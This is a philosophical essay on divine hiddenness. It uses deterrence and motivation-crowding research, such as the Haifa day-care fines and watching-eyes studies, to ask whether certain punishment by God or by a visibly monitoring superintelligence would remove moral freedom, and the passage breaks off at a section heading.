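The philosopher Helen De Cruz has asked what the cognitive science of religion, which studies how ordinary mental processes give rise to religious beliefs, implies for this debate. According to *Hidden Divinity and Religious Belief* (Dumsday, 2017), a review of the anthology containing her essay, De Cruz concludes that people naturally tend to believe in supernatural beings but have no innate tendency to believe in God. She also argues that culture and individual psychology affect who becomes an atheist, and cites a correlation between atheism and autism. If she is right, some people are nonbelievers through no fault of their own, which supports Schellenberg against critics who think every nonbeliever is to blame.

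De Cruz also cites cross-cultural research linking widespread belief in hell with lower crime rates, and widespread belief in heaven but not hell with higher ones. She takes this to support the opposing view, that the open presence of a God who might punish people would impede their free choice.

Shariff and Rhemtulla (2012), in *Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates*, compared international surveys of 143,197 people in 67 countries with crime statistics. Belief in hell predicted lower crime and belief in heaven predicted higher crime, so crime tended to be higher the more belief in heaven exceeded belief in hell. The comparison can't fully control for other differences between countries, and crime figures depend on how willing people are to report crimes. The comparison also can't show whether the people who believed in hell were the ones obeying the law.

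Belief in hell could reduce crime without taking away anyone's choice. Street lighting and police patrols reduce crime too, and nobody thinks they take away residents' moral freedom. People still commit crimes in countries where nearly everyone believes in hell. The figures suggest that the belief deterred some people who would otherwise have done wrong, but not others.

People who believe in a God who only rewards seem, if anything, less law-abiding. This difference between belief in heaven and belief in hell fits the suggestion that Paul felt free partly because he expected mercy. Dumsday notes that De Cruz's conclusion follows only if God couldn't reveal himself clearly without also revealing something about punishment after death.

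### What certain punishment does to offenders

Criminologists have been able to observe how people respond to threats from courts and police. Nagin (2013) reviewed this research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. He found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences prevents much crime.

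This gives Murray and Swinburne some support. A watcher who never missed anything would raise the chance of being caught to 100%, and Nagin's review suggests that this chance matters most. The review also raises a problem for the proposal that an evident God could protect our freedom by punishing gently. If people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the severity of the punishment, a mild judge who saw everything might deter wrongdoing nearly as well as a severe one. But Nagin's evidence concerns changes within the ordinary range, such as adding police officers to a district, and nobody knows whether the effect continues up to certainty.

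Hawaii's HOPE programme tried to make punishment more certain for people on probation. A judge warned them that every failed drug test or missed appointment would send them to jail promptly, usually for a few days. *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) reported a trial that randomly assigned 493 probationers to HOPE or ordinary probation. Over the next year, police arrested 21% of the HOPE group for new crimes and 47% of the others. The HOPE group failed 13% of its drug tests, and the others failed 46%.

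*Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore et al., 2016) reports that a similar programme, tested on more than 1,500 probationers in four other American counties, made little difference to arrests. Even in Hawaii, some people went on taking drugs after hearing the judge's warning, though they knew that the tests were frequent. Schellenberg could use them as examples, with two reservations. A few days in jail is a small penalty, so Murray wouldn't expect it to coerce anyone. And many of the probationers may have been addicted, in which case their drug use isn't a clear example of freely choosing to do wrong.

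Some people also commit crimes when they are certain to die. A man who kills his family and then himself has accepted a heavier penalty than most courts could impose, so even that penalty doesn't make murder impossible for everybody. Murray can accept this, because he claims only that an evident God would coerce many people, and because a man in despair may no longer care what happens to him, a condition Murray calls wantonness.

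### Eyes on the wall and gods who punish

Psychologists have tested whether hints of a watcher improve behaviour. Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006), in *Cues of Being Watched Enhance Cooperation in a Real-World Setting*, studied a university coffee room where 48 people were supposed to pay for their drinks through an honesty box. For ten weeks the researchers changed the picture above the price list each week, alternating between flowers and a pair of eyes. People paid nearly three times as much in the weeks with eyes.

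The later *Artificial Surveillance Cues Do Not Increase Generosity* (Northover et al., 2017) combined more than two dozen experiments and found that pictures of eyes had no overall effect on how much people gave, or on whether they gave anything. *Do 'Watching Eyes' Influence Antisocial Behavior?* (Dear, Dutton and Fox, 2019) combined 15 experiments on behaviour such as littering and theft, and estimated that pictures of eyes reduced it by 35%. Eyes may discourage bad behaviour without encouraging generosity. Neither result shows anything like the complete loss of temptation that Swinburne describes, since even a 35% reduction would leave about two-thirds of the bad behaviour.

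Experiments have given mixed evidence on whether reminding people of God makes them more generous. Shariff and Norenzayan (2007), in *God Is Watching You*, had 50 people unscramble sentences and then divide ten dollars between themselves and a stranger. Those whose sentences included words such as "divine" and "God" gave away $4.22 on average, and the others gave $1.84. Gomes and McCullough (2015), in *The Effects of Implicit Religious Primes on Dictator Game Allocations*, repeated the experiment in a preregistered study with many more people and found no such effect. Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Religious Priming*, pooled 93 studies with 11,653 participants and concluded that the effect was real but didn't reliably occur in people who weren't religious. Pooling can't fully correct for unsuccessful experiments that nobody published, so Gomes and McCullough's result deserves a good deal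 of weight.

These reminders affect people for a few minutes. Studies of people who already believe in a punishing god come closer to Murray's question. *Moralistic Gods, Supernatural Punishment and the Expansion of Human Sociality* (Purzycki et al., 2016) reports on a game played by 591 people in eight communities, from Siberian herders to villagers in Fiji. Each player had 30 coins and two cups. One cup might be for a distant stranger of the same religion and the other for the player. Before each roll of a die, the player silently picked a cup, and the die determined whether the coin should go into that cup or the other one. Nobody else knew which cup the player had picked, so players could cheat without being caught. An honest player would end up with about 15 coins in each cup.

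People who believed that their god knew human thoughts and punished wrongdoers put more coins in the distant stranger's cup. *Moralizing Gods, Impartiality and Religious Parochialism across 15 Societies* (Lang et al., 2019) extended the work to 2,228 people and found a broadly similar pattern. The game measures something close to the temptation in Glaucon's story, and belief in a watchful god seems to reduce cheating. But the researchers did not assign beliefs at random, and communities that worship such gods may also teach fairness in other ways. The effect was a shift in the average, so many believers may have felt just as tempted but resisted more often, which would not suggest a loss of freedom.

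### What would settle the disagreement

None of the people in these studies faced a watcher they knew to be infallible. People in the coffee room knew that a photograph can't see, the probationers knew that a drug test can miss something, and the coin players may have varied widely in how confidently they believed in their gods. Researchers could not ethically threaten anyone with eternal punishment, nor could they make the threat credible.

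To test whether certainty of punishment removes the choice to do wrong, we would need to observe people who are certain that someone will see and punish a particular wrong, who don't expect forgiveness, and who have an ordinary desire to do it. If hardly any of them ever did it deliberately, that would be good evidence for Murray and Swinburne, especially if offending fell gradually as detection became more likely and then collapsed when it became certain. If a fair number still did it after thinking it over, Schellenberg would be right that certainty leaves the choice open.

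Swinburne also predicts what kind of wrongdoing would remain, which is easier to check among existing believers. He expects those with the strongest awareness of God to commit quick, thoughtless wrongs but almost never planned ones. A researcher could ask people how often they feel that God is present, then compare their thoughtless offences with their deliberate ones. If the deliberate ones didn't fall any faster as the sense of God's presence grew, his explanation of Paul would be weakened. The study would have to separate people who expect mercy from those who expect punishment, because wrongdoing by people who don't fear punishment isn't evidence about the effect of fear.

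## Whether being watched changes why people act well

Studies of offending can show whether people who expect punishment behave better, but they can't show whether people who fear punishment can still act from duty, which is the question Kant and Watkins disagree about.

Watkins and Kant disagree about how the threat of punishment affects the motives of the woman selling the car with bad brakes. Suppose she already cares whether the buyer gets hurt, and then learns that a judge will certainly punish her if she keeps quiet. She may go on caring just as much and have an extra reason to speak up, or the threat may make her care less. Watkins's argument requires only that she could go on caring, while Kant's requires that in everyone the threat either drives out the better motive or stops it from developing.

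Psychologists and economists have tested a milder claim than Kant's, that outside rewards, penalties or controls can weaken a person's own reasons for acting. This effect is called motivation crowding. The economist Samuel Bowles warned in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"* (2008) that laws written to restrain selfish people may weaken the moral motives of decent people.

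Researchers have suggested several ways that rewards, controls and fines could change why people act well. People who are rewarded for something they used to choose freely may feel that someone else now directs them, and come to see it as a job. They may take a control as a sign that nobody trusts them. If there is a fine, they may see it as a price they can decide to pay and no longer feel an obligation. A reward may also take away their chance to show good character, because other people can no longer tell whether they acted for the reward.

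### Rewards for things people enjoy

The oldest experiments test the idea that rewards make people feel less self-directed. Researchers typically pay some people, but not others, to do a puzzle that they would all happily do for free. Later they leave everyone alone with the puzzle and see who keeps working on it.

Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, combined 128 studies and found that rewards generally made people less likely to carry on with a task. The effect was −0.40 standard deviations when people were rewarded for taking part, −0.36 when they were rewarded for finishing and −0.28 when the reward depended on how well they did. If time spent on the task follows a bell curve, −0.40 means that the average rewarded person carried on for less time than about two-thirds of the unrewarded people, though about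 a third of the rewarded people carried on for longer than the average unrewarded person.

Psychologists have argued about this result for decades. In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled the studies and concluded that the harm was limited and easy to prevent. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) called that analysis seriously flawed in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*. Cameron, Banko and Pierce replied the same year in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues*.

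Even if Deci and his colleagues are right, we can't learn much about duty from their studies. Someone who gets bored with a puzzle has lost a pleasure, which Kant would count as an inclination. Deci and his colleagues also found that praise had the opposite effect from payment and made people more likely to carry on. So a watcher who praised good work without paying for it might strengthen people's own motives.

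### A fine for collecting a child late

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), the best-known study of penalties, is about an actual obligation. It covered ten private day-care centres in Haifa that closed at four in the afternoon. When a parent came late, a teacher had to stay behind with the child. For four weeks the researchers only counted late parents. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came ten or more minutes late. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. At the start of the seventeenth week the centres cancelled the fine without explanation.

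Average number of late pick-ups per centre per week:

| | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled in the centres that introduced the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. Parents were sure the centre would detect them, so the study tests a certain but mild penalty. But teachers had always known who was late and commonly wrote down the names, so the fine only added a punishment to watching that was already happening.

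One explanation is that the fine turned an obligation into a purchase. A mother who used to leave work early to avoid keeping the teacher waiting could now think of the extra half hour as something she had paid for, even though the money went to the owner and not the teacher. If this is what happened, the penalty did weaken a moral motive.

Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest an explanation that doesn't involve moral motives. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and they may have worried that the owner would expel their child. An owner who charges 10 shekels for lateness probably won't expel a child for it, so parents could infer from the fine that the penalty was small. On this account, parents were acting prudently from the start, and they kept coming late after the fine ended because they still had no reason to expect anything worse.

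In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment with changes that the economist Ariel Rubinstein had suggested, including the managers' agreement that he could call them and ask about it. They used the same fine in another ten-centre design and recorded how often each family was late. Lateness rose again, and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was larger in families that had often been late before. If the fine increased lateness mainly by destroying a strong sense of duty, we might have expected the punctual families to change most, although some of them may have been punctual only because they finished work early.

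The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, got the opposite result when it began in January 2013 to fine parents who were late to collect children from its 32 after-school centres. According to *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014), late pick-ups fell from an average of 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had asked parents to help design the fine and had justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and with the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

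Deschamps and Pénin attribute the fall in lateness to all of these differences from Haifa. They compare one year with the next in a single town, so they can't tell which difference mattered or whether lateness would have fallen anyway. The threat of exclusion fits Gneezy and Rustichini's point about information, because parents in Asnières knew they could face something worse than the fine.

Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, separated the price explanation from several others. They paid people in advance to do a task, and anyone who didn't do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some people could break the agreement without a fine, while others had to pay the partner either a small fine or one proportional to the extra work. The average amount of work was the same in all three cases, but when there was a fine, people whom a separate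 measure had classed as selfish worked more, and those classed as caring about others worked less.

The researchers then made the fine payable to themselves instead of the partner. People could no longer see it as payment for the partner's extra work, and the caring people kept the agreement more often. So the fine, which had weakened this behaviour when it looked like a price, strengthened it once it looked like a punishment.

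This result should worry a defender of Kant, because divine punishment is normally not a price. Going to hell does not compensate the person who was cheated. The clever young man in *The Republic*, with his offerings to the gods, does treat divine punishment as a price. An evident God might well crowd out people's better motives if he accepted such offerings, but might not if he refused them.

### Control and distrust

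In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) studied distrust with a game between an agent and a principal. The agent has 120 units of money and decides how many to give the principal, who receives two units for each one given. Before the agent decides, the principal can either require a minimum gift or let the agent give any amount.

Suppose the minimum is 10 units. A selfish agent who would have given nothing now gives 10, so the principal gains 20. A generous agent who would have given 30 may resent the rule and give only 10, which costs the principal 40. The principal therefore loses from the rule if generous agents are common enough and resentful enough. Falk and Kosfeld found that most agents gave less when the principal set a minimum. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the rule as a sign of distrust.

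Others have found smaller effects. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in a note also called *The Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated part of the experiment and described the attempt as unsuccessful. *Hidden Costs of Control* reports that the results of three repetitions with 364 subjects largely conflicted with the original, and that control mostly discouraged agents only a little. The same subjects answered questions about imagined jobs, and their answers were closer to the original findings than their choices in the experiment were. People may overestimate how much control would bother them.

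After a fourth repetition, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (*Hidden costs of control*, 2012) largely confirmed that the effect exists. *The Hidden Costs of Control*, a page in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. Landry, Lange and colleagues (*Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*) found little support for such costs in a field experiment with nearly 3,000 households. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) note that the share of people who dislike control varies between studies in different countries, and suggest that the institutions people live under may be the reason. If so, people who had grown up with an evident God might not mind a watcher that we would find insulting.

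The principal in this game rules out the smallest gifts but doesn't watch or punish anyone. The agent minds the restriction because she could have trusted him instead. An all-knowing God can't choose whether to see what people do, so being seen by God isn't a sign of distrust. God would choose whether to punish, but a law that applies to everyone doesn't single anyone out as untrustworthy.

### Losing the chance to look good

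Crowding can also happen when nobody's moral motives change. In Bénabou and Tirole's mathematical model (*Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, 2006), people do good because they care about the good itself, want whatever reward is on offer, and want to look generous. Other people see what someone does but must guess why. A large contribution is good evidence of generosity when there is no reward, but when there is one, it might just show that the person likes money.

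In a simple case of the model, the average person's contribution is

altruism + reward + image concern ÷ (1 + θ² × reward²)

Here θ (theta) measures how much people differ in their love of money compared with how much they differ in altruism. The larger it is, the more quickly a reward makes a good deed look mercenary. If altruism is 4, image concern is 14.6 and θ is 0.2, which are values that Bénabou and Tirole use in one of their graphs, then the contributions come out as follows:

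| Reward | From altruism | From the reward | From wanting to look good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 14.6 | 18.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 7.3 | 16.3 |
| 15 | 4 | 15 | 1.5 | 20.5 |

A reward of 5 halves the credit people get for contributing, and they contribute less than they did with no reward. A reward of 15 removes nearly all the credit but is large enough to make up for the loss. Altruism is the same in every row. So when a reward or a fine makes people behave worse, as in Haifa, they may be just as moral as before and have lost only the chance to be admired.

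The same holds when people judge themselves. Bénabou and Tirole point out that people remember what they did better than why they did it, so they judge their own characters partly by their past acts. Someone who returns wallets only where there are cameras can't tell from his record whether he is honest. Glaucon's problem therefore applies to self-judgment too, because the man can't run the test on himself either.

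Bénabou and Tirole think the model explains an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, who invited 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52% of the women and 28% of the men agreed. When offered about $7, only 30% of the women agreed, while the men's rate rose to 37%, a difference that could easily be chance. When donors could pass the money on to a cancer charity, 53% of the women and 33% of the men agreed. Bénabou and Tirole suppose that women care more than men about seeming compassionate, to others and to themselves, which would explain why the women agreed more often without payment and why the charity option restored their willingness. But the women might also have thought it wrong to take money for blood, in which case the payment removed a moral reason to give and not just an opportunity to look good.

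Being seen can motivate people as much as being paid. Postal voting in Switzerland made it easier to vote but harder for neighbours to see who had voted. Bénabou and Tirole cite a study by Patricia Funk which found that overall turnout didn't rise, and that turnout in small communities fell. Some people had apparently been voting in order to be seen at the polling station. If an evident watcher made everyone's conduct public, more people might do good in order to be seen, but others would have more reason to suspect them of doing it for show.

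If God knows people's thoughts, a seller who is honest for the buyer's sake can be sure that God knows her motive, even if her neighbours put her honesty down to fear. An evident God would therefore spoil her chance to impress her neighbours but not her chance to impress God. Kant wouldn't have given her moral credit for acting on a wish to impress either, so the crowding in this model doesn't remove anything he valued.

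### When enforcement helps

Deschamps and Pénin estimate that only 0.6% of pick-ups in Asnières were late before there was a fine. They think most parents had come to believe that lateness was wrong, but that each parent's commitment depended partly on the others. The mayor complained that one parent had turned up an hour after closing time, and that somebody had seen him shopping at Monoprix beforehand. If he got away with it, other parents might wonder why they were rushing.

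Suppose ten households share a well during a drought. Nine would gladly limit themselves if the others did, and the tenth takes all it can get. If nothing stops the tenth, the others will see the water fall and start taking more too, although none of them is selfish. If an enforcer is certain to punish anyone who takes too much, the tenth obeys from fear, and the nine can do what they thought was fair. The enforcer protects their motive of fairness by removing the fear of being the only one who acts on it. An evident God could give this assurance more reliably than any human enforcer.

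Penalties can also reduce cooperation. Deschamps and Pénin describe experiments by Mulder and colleagues (2006) in which players took sanctions as a sign that the others were unlikely to cooperate. If players had trusted one another at first, the sanctions could make them cooperate less.

Bénabou and Tirole's model helps explain when penalties work. If most people are fairly altruistic and good excuses are rare, people behave well mainly to avoid shame, and penalties and shame reinforce each other. If good behaviour is unusual, people behave well for honour, and penalties weaken that motive. This may partly explain why the fines had such different effects, since about one pick-up in twenty was late in Haifa even before the fine.

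Upbringing is the most familiar case in which enforcement seems to produce good motives. Suppose a father makes his daughter feed her rabbit every evening and checks that she does. At first she feeds it to avoid a scolding, but a year later she does it because the rabbit would otherwise go hungry. Kant's comparison with leading-strings and Watkins's objection both rely on this kind of development, and hardly anyone doubts that it happens. Experiments on rewards for enjoyable activities don't count against it, because parents mostly enforce things that children don't yet care about, so there is usually no motive to crowd out.

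It is harder to say how much the checking contributed. The father presumably also told her why rabbits need feeding and set an example, and she was growing up anyway. He stopped checking at some point, which is how he knows that she cares. An evident God would never stop watching, so the comparison helps Watkins only if the girl could have come to care about the rabbit while her father was still checking. That seems likely, since children often grow fond of pets while their parents supervise them, but this is an everyday impression, not an experimental result.

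### Lost motives and hidden ones

These experiments give Kant some support, because they make it reasonable to think that outside incentives sometimes weaken better motives, especially when the incentives look like prices or insults. But Kant claims that *no* act would be done from duty, and the effects are far too small to support that. During the Haifa fine, roughly nine pick-ups in ten were still on time, although being late cost only $2.70. Some penalties strengthened good behaviour, and some of the crowding out may have affected only people's wish to look good.

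Kant could fairly reply that a fine of 10 shekels is nothing like the prospect of eternity, but that doesn't show that a larger penalty would destroy moral motives. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a reward of 1,000 would explain nearly all of people's behavior, but their altruism would still be 4. An enormous penalty would certainly hide good motives, which was Glaucon's complaint.

So we need an experiment that can show whether a motive has been lost or only hidden. Gneezy and Rustichini came close by cancelling the fine, but by then parents had learned from it that nothing worse would happen to them. A better design would choose at random who faces a penalty, so that people could infer nothing from it about whether their employer trusts them or how strict the employer is.

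A hypothetical company hires people to process elderly customers' bills. Some bills contain obvious overcharges, and reporting one takes ten minutes of unpaid time. Half the workers, chosen by lottery, are under a rule that a computer will catch every overcharge they fail to report and dock their wages. The rule ends after a month, on a date announced in advance, and the workers know that nobody will check after that. Suppose the workers who never had the rule report 60% of the overcharges. If the others also fall to 60%, the penalty had only hidden their motive. If they fall to 40%, it weakened the motive, and if they keep reporting 75%, it taught them to care or at least gave them a good habit.

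This experiment would miss a motive that disappears while the penalty is in force and returns afterwards, which matters a great deal if the watcher is a God who never leaves. To test for this, the company could penalize every unreported overcharge equally and vary how much the customer stands to lose. A worker who cares only about her wages has no reason to treat a $200 overcharge differently from a $2 one. If workers report the $200 overcharges first, or phone those customers when the rule doesn't require it, they are still thinking about the customers while the penalty is in force.

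Arpaly would count that as the right sort of reason. Kant would ask whether the workers acted from duty or only from sympathy, and no experiment of this kind could show which. He thought nobody can be certain, even about their own acts, that duty alone moved them.

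## What a visibly monitoring superintelligence would do to moral choice

A computer that catches every overcharge in one office is a small version of a watcher that people might one day build. A superintelligence with access to cameras, phones and bank records could observe most of what people do, and if its makers announced its existence, nobody could reasonably doubt it. Murray's argument would then seem to apply to it as well as to God.

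But Murray thinks God has to keep the threat of punishment unclear only because Christian teaching fixes its other features. No such teaching constrains a superintelligence, so its designers could decide how severely it punished people, how often, how soon and for what, and they could publish their decisions.

### What a designer could change

Suppose a man looks after his elderly aunt's money. He forgot to visit her on Sunday and wants to tell her that his car broke down. The lie is worth 20 to him because it would spare him an awkward conversation. He could also empty her savings account, which would be worth 20,000 to him.

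If the superintelligence fined him 25 for the lie, he would end up 5 worse off, so lying would be imprudent. The fine wouldn't be coercion in Murray's sense, because people often reasonably pay a little too much for things, but it would still give him a selfish reason to tell the truth. If the fine were only 15, he might start to think of lies as something he can buy, as some parents in Haifa seem to have thought of lateness.

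The designers could also have the system check only some of what it records. If it checked one lie in twenty, chosen at random, and the fine were 200, his expected loss would be 10 and he would gain by lying. Criminologists find that the chance of being caught matters more than the size of the penalty, so checking less often might relieve the pressure more than lowering the fines. Random checks would also be unfair, since two people who told the same lie could pay different amounts.

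Delaying the fine is a clumsy way to relieve the pressure. If the man cares 5% less about a loss for each year he has to wait for it, a fine of 200 that he is certain to get would have to come about 45 years later before it mattered less to him than the 20 he gains. The system would then fine him at eighty for a lie he told his aunt at thirty-five.

Changing the scope of the rules works better. Murray doesn't treat scope as something God could adjust, but designers could leave small lies out. Nobody would then have a selfish reason to avoid them, and the system could still punish theft as severely as its designers liked.

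Whatever its designers chose, a superintelligence would also differ from Kant's God because, as far as anyone knows, it couldn't punish or reward the dead. A woman who died to save someone else would be giving up everything, so the kind of sacrifice that Cullison admires would still be possible. Kant's argument depends on people being certain of both a judge and an afterlife, and a superintelligence would make them certain only of the judge.

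### Three designs

The table compares three systems that everyone knows about. The sums assume that any penalty is certain, prompt and ten times the man's gain, and they leave out the police and his conscience.

| System | Lying about the visit | Emptying the account | Where he could act well with no penalty to explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: punishes every wrong | 20 − 200 = −180 | 20,000 − 200,000 = −180,000 | Only in doing more than his duty, such as visiting more often than he promised |
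| Limited: punishes only grave harm, under published limits | 20 − 0 = +20 | 20,000 − 200,000 = −180,000 | Honesty, promises and kindness in ordinary life, and anything beyond his duty |
| Silent: sees everything, punishes nothing and tells nobody | 20 − 0 = +20 | 20,000 − 0 = +20,000 | Everywhere |

The last column doesn't predict what he will do or why. Under the strict system he might still be honest because he loves his aunt, and Arpaly would give him credit for it. But he could never show that motive by doing his duty against his own interest, which is Glaucon's complaint again.

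A strict system would also need an answer to every moral question, including those that decent people disagree about. In the Vox article *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI’s biggest problem*, Samuel (2025) notes that philosophers have argued for millennia without agreeing on a moral theory. She adds that breaking rules is sometimes good, as when Rosa Parks refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger in 1955.

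If a superintelligence had enforced Alabama's segregation laws perfectly, Parks would have been certain of punishment and would still have had to choose between her conscience and her interests, like the man Kant's prince threatens with the gallows. An enforcer that is sometimes wrong about morality therefore leaves people more opportunities for moral courage than one that is always right. People would become like the puppets Kant describes only if the enforcer's verdicts were correct and they knew it, though this is no reason to build a mistaken enforcer.

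Swinburne would object that the limited system leaves people free to commit only venial sins, whereas he most wants to preserve the graver choices.

There are two good replies to him. First, few people are tempted to ruin their aunts, so most of us would lose a choice we never seriously consider. Second, murder ends all of the victim's moral choices, so a system that deters it protects a great deal of moral freedom even if it takes some away from would-be murderers.

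People have no reason to fear the silent system, provided that everyone believes in its silence, but it also gives the aunt no help. Rabbi Daniel Weiner raises a similar difficulty about God in AI and Faith's *The Benevolence of Big God*, where he discusses Rabbi Akiva's saying that all is foreseen but free will is given. The saying explains why God would not interfere with human choices, but Weiner admits that it has disturbing implications for a God who watches passively. He thinks that the power to protect people brings a responsibility for justice. If he is right, the designers of a silent system would be partly responsible whenever it recorded a cruelty that they could have had it report.

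### People on their best behavior

The best argument for visible monitoring starts from the aunt's point of view. She needs her savings, and it makes little difference to her whether her nephew leaves them alone from love or from fear. Visible monitoring could also do most of its good without punishing anyone, because people who expect to be punished for doing wrong have a reason not to do it.

Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, made a confident version of this argument in September 2024. Ma (2025), in *Larry Ellison once predicted ‘citizens will be on their best behavior’*, reports that Ellison told financial analysts that AI would process footage from cameras on cars, front doors and police officers. He said police and citizens would both behave because "we are constantly recording and reporting everything that's going on".

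Larry Ellison gave the example of a man whom five police officers in Memphis beat to death. 404 Media's *Larry Ellison's AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here* quotes his account of how the technology would have prevented it. The officers' body cameras would have sent live video to headquarters, and the AI would have recognised the attack and set off an alarm to alert the police chief immediately.

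Cameras were filming when the officers in Memphis beat Tyre Nichols, so being recorded didn't restrain them. Ellison could fairly reply that nobody was watching at the time and that his system would be. But then the deterrent is whatever happens after the alarm, rather than the camera.

Research on existing cameras suggests the same thing. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019), in *A Randomized Control Trial Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras*, followed 2,224 police officers in Washington, D.C., after a lottery decided who would wear a camera. They detected no effect on how often officers used force or how many complaints citizens made. 404 Media attributes such results partly to the many cases in which officers filmed committing brutality face no severe consequences.

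Cameras aimed at the public do somewhat better. Piza and colleagues (2019), in *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention*, pooled four decades of studies and found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them. The effect was clearest in car parks, and there was no significant effect on violent crime. Many violent people are angry or drunk and aren't thinking about consequences, and a superintelligence would not change that by watching more carefully. It might reduce violence by responding faster, but then it would be preventing violence rather than influencing anyone's choice.

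Mistakes would weaken the deterrent as well as harm the innocent. 404 Media lists Black men whom facial recognition misidentified, sensors that reported gunshots when nobody had fired, and school scanners that flagged notebooks as weapons. If the system might fine the nephew whether or not he lied, he would have less reason to tell the truth. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer such errors, but people would have to believe this for the deterrent to keep its strength.

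None of this evidence bears on moral worth, and Ellison didn't claim it would. Being on one's best behavior usually means behaving well for an audience, as children do when their grandparents come to lunch. A defender of monitoring can accept that and still argue that having fewer victims is worth some loss of moral credit. That seems right for murder but is much less obvious for lies about missed visits, where the harm is small and honesty matters mostly because it shows how one person regards another.

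### Freedoms that nobody misses

Some people think nothing is lost when a wrong becomes impossible or pointless. The philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold, writing for the University of Cambridge, point out that giving up the freedom to keep slaves, send children to work in factories or smoke in restaurants was a sign of progress. They expect machines better than us at doing right would discourage other lapses we now take for granted, such as favouring our own tribe over strangers.

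People in Britain today deserve no credit for not owning slaves, since hardly any of them could own one or would consider it. If moral worth mattered above everything else, it would be better to make slave-owning legal again so that people could earn credit by refusing. Nobody believes that, so nobody thinks that opportunities for moral credit justify any amount of harm to other people.

Defenders of hiddenness can reply that people who can't own slaves still face many other moral choices, whereas an evident God would affect every moral choice. Price and Vold's examples support removing some choices, one at a time, after people have argued about them, but they don't show that we would lose nothing by removing them all.

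The people who ended slavery often had to break the law or offend their neighbours to do it. An enforcer that punished everything most respectable people considered wrong in 1750 would have punished those who helped slaves to escape, and might have delayed the change of opinion that we now call progress. A system limited to grave harms would run the same risk if its designers put the wrong things on the list, so people would need some way to change it.

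Price and Vold have their own doubts about whether people are ready for "ethical overlords". They also ask whether machines might curtail our options so skilfully that we wouldn't notice, and whether we want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo". Their present-day example is an AI that allocates resources in a health system. It might be fairer and more efficient than people, but senior doctors would lose some of their discretion.

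A doctor who can no longer favour a friend's mother is spared a temptation, and patients are better off. But she also loses chances to show mercy and good judgment in cases the rules don't cover. It is hard to prevent the favouritism without losing the mercy and judgment, because they all depend on the same discretion.

### What being watched does to character

Price and Vold ask which choices we would lose, while other philosophers ask what would happen to the people making the choices that remained. In *Does Surveillance Make Us Morally Better?*, Emrys Westacott imagines that God had pointed a closed-circuit television camera at the forbidden tree in the Garden of Eden. Eve reaches for the fruit and notices the camera just in time to stop.

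Westacott first gives the case for cameras. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Big Brother Is Watching* (2010), he says that Kantians ought to welcome surveillance, because the more complete it is, the more closely duty and self-interest coincide. On this view, cameras are also more effective than an all-seeing God, because people can see them and what happens to those who ignore them. People get used to behaving well, and eventually wrongdoing becomes almost inconceivable.

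Kant would not have welcomed a visibly monitoring superintelligence, since he thought certainty about God would reduce human conduct to a puppet show. The argument that good behavior under watch can become habit is more persuasive. Most of us don't steal from shops, and few of us think about the guards as we walk past the shelves. If that habit began with a fear of getting caught, it no longer depends on that fear.

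Habits can also depend on the conditions that produced them. A driver who slows down for a speed camera every morning may have formed a habit of slowing down only for that camera. A superintelligence that never switched off, unlike the father who stopped checking on the rabbit, would give people no chance to find out whether their habits depended on being watched.

He concludes, in a passage that Schneier (2010) quotes in *Surveillance and Morality*, that the effect is complicated. In some settings surveillance keeps people on track and strengthens good habits until they become second nature, but in others it holds people back morally by obscuring what he calls the saintly ideal of doing right with no thought of oneself. He grants that this ideal is utopian and won't keep drunk drivers off the road or make people pay their taxes, but he thinks it is still worth keeping alive. Celia Wren,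 who recommended the article to readers of Commonweal, quotes his comparison of constant surveillance to a magnetic force that alters the course of our moral ambitions.

It's unclear how the ideal would die out, since people living under a strict system could still read about those who lost everything by doing right. But children learn what honesty is mostly from the people around them. A girl learns about honesty when her mother drives back to a shop to return too much change. If she knows that the till would have reported the mistake anyway, she may learn only that her mother is sensible. After a few generations, people might find the old stories hard to believe and think that anyone who claimed to act for somebody else's sake was showing off.

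Westacott's examples also suggest where monitoring should stop. With drunk driving and tax evasion, we care far more about results than reasons, and nobody gets much moral education from resisting them. A limited system could police those wrongs and leave the shopkeeper's change alone. This wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks being watched is harmful even when no penalty follows, and some evidence supports that view.

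### Lawful things that people stop doing

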